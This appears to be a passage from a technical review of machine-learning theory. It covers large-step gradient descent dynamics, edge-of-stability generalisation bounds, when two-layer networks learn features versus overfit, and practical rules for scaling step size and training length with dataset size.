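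Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, use a loss with two weights, e^(−u)v², to explain why GD need not diverge. A step of GD changes the weights to

u + ηe^(−u)v² and v(1 − 2ηe^(−u))

The curvature along v is 2e^(−u). The table starts at u = 2 and v = 0.1. It uses η = 10, so the threshold 2/η is 0.2.

| Step | u | v | Curvature along v | Loss |
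|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.0104 |
| 4 | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.0317 |
| 6 | 2.87 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.0016 |
| 7 | 2.88 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.00003 |

At first each step overshoots, so v changes sign and grows in magnitude. This growth also pushes u upwards, which reduces the curvature. By step 4 the curvature is below the threshold, and v starts to shrink. A proof that requires the loss to fall at every step would not cover this case, because the loss rises more than twentyfold before it falls sharply.

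Tarmoun and colleagues prove convergence rates of this kind for linear classifiers on certain symmetric, separable datasets. These rates describe training and do not bound the population risk. Large steps can leave part of the weights pointing away from the maximum-margin direction however long training lasts, so faster training does not guarantee better predictions. *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that others have extended accelerated rates for large steps to two-layer networks.

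Tuci and colleagues bound the generalisation gap at the edge of stability. With a constant step size, SGD may keep moving within a bounded region of weight space, called an attractor, instead of settling at one point. Their bound covers the largest gap anywhere on the attractor and depends on the attractor's "sharpness dimension", which can be much smaller than the number of weights.

This measure builds on the Lyapunov dimension from chaos theory. Suppose each step stretches distances in two directions and shrinks them in a third, with logarithmic rates 0.2, 0.1 and −0.5. The first two rates add up to 0.3, and including the third makes the sum negative, so the Lyapunov dimension is 2 + 0.3/0.5 = 2.6.

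Tuci and colleagues tested their approach on fully connected networks and GPT-2. Their theorem covers training that the stability theorems exclude, but it bounds only the generalisation gap, and only in the long run. An excess risk bound must also show that the training loss is low, and a rule for early stopping would need a bound on the generalisation gap at earlier steps.

### When networks learn features and when they overfit

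Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculate the timing of feature learning and overfitting. Their network is

f_W(x) = (1/m) Σ_k a_k φ(⟨w_k, x⟩)

Gradient flow trains both layers. The labels are a function of one direction in the input space, plus noise. The number of examples n and the input dimension d go to infinity together, and then the width m does, with n/(dm) held fixed.

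If the output weights a_k start at order 1, training has three stages. Time t is in rescaled units here, so it can't be compared directly with ηT.

| Time t | Training error | Test error | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Falls | Falls with it | Finds the relevant direction |
| Between 1 and m | Falls slowly | Roughly constant | Keeps a small generalisation gap |
| Order m and longer | Falls to zero | Rises | Fits the noise and loses the direction it had learned |

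Overfitting starts late because fitting noise requires large output weights a_k. The network's ability to fit random labels is at most of order √(d/n) times the average size of these weights. Since n is proportional to dm, this average must reach order √m before the network can fit the noise. When the labels are pure noise, the output weights grow like t/√m before then, so they reach √m at a time of order m.

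The calculation keeps n/(dm) fixed, so a network with twice as many units is also trained on twice as many examples. It therefore does not imply that widening a network on the same dataset postpones overfitting in proportion.

The result also depends on the initial scale of the output weights. If they start at order √m, their contribution has the same scale as in Lei and colleagues' networks, where the output weights are ±1/√m. With this initialisation, the network first behaves like a kernel method and learns the best linear approximation to the target. After that, the hidden weights move at right angles to the relevant direction, so the training error falls but the test error does not improve.

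Montanari and Urbani obtain these results with a method from statistical physics and a Gaussian approximation to the network. They also prove two simpler results that support the separation of timescales. For pure noise, their predictions agreed closely with SGD on actual two-layer networks. Their formulas predict the test error itself rather than an upper bound on it, but they are approximations in a limit and give no excess risk guarantee for a given n and m.

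The loss can be a poor guide to this timing. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that a linear network with small starting weights can align its features with the data while the loss stays at its initial value. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) finds that a newly added feature takes time of order m to escape its slow start. That theorem assumes training on the whole population, so it has no generalisation gap. An early plateau in the loss is therefore not enough reason to stop training, though a sustained rise in held-out error may be.

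### What a practitioner can use

The bounds are most useful for deciding how to change η and T when the amount of data changes. The table shows how much to multiply each by when n quadruples. It omits logarithmic factors, and the row for smoother targets uses Zhou and colleagues' kernel result.

| Setting | Step size η | Steps T | Horizon ηT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, noisy regression, α = 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
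| SGD, noisy regression, α = ½ | 0.63 | 4 | 2.5 |
| SGD, smoother target, β = 1 and γ = ½ | 0.33 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| GD, noisy regression, α = 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SGD, noise-free regression with α = 1, or separable classification | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Noisy labels call for smaller SGD steps as the dataset grows, and clean labels do not.

Suppose 0.02 is the best step size for one pass over 10,000 noisy examples. A sensible first guess is then 0.01 for one pass over 40,000 similar examples, and 0.002 for five passes over those 40,000, which keeps the horizon the same as for the single pass.

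These are starting points for a search. None of the experiments described here varied n and retuned η to check the exponents. The theory also assumes a constant step size, one example per step and a network that widens as n grows. People who keep the same network as n grows, or use large batches or adaptive step sizes, are working outside these assumptions and should choose the final step size and stopping time on held-out examples.
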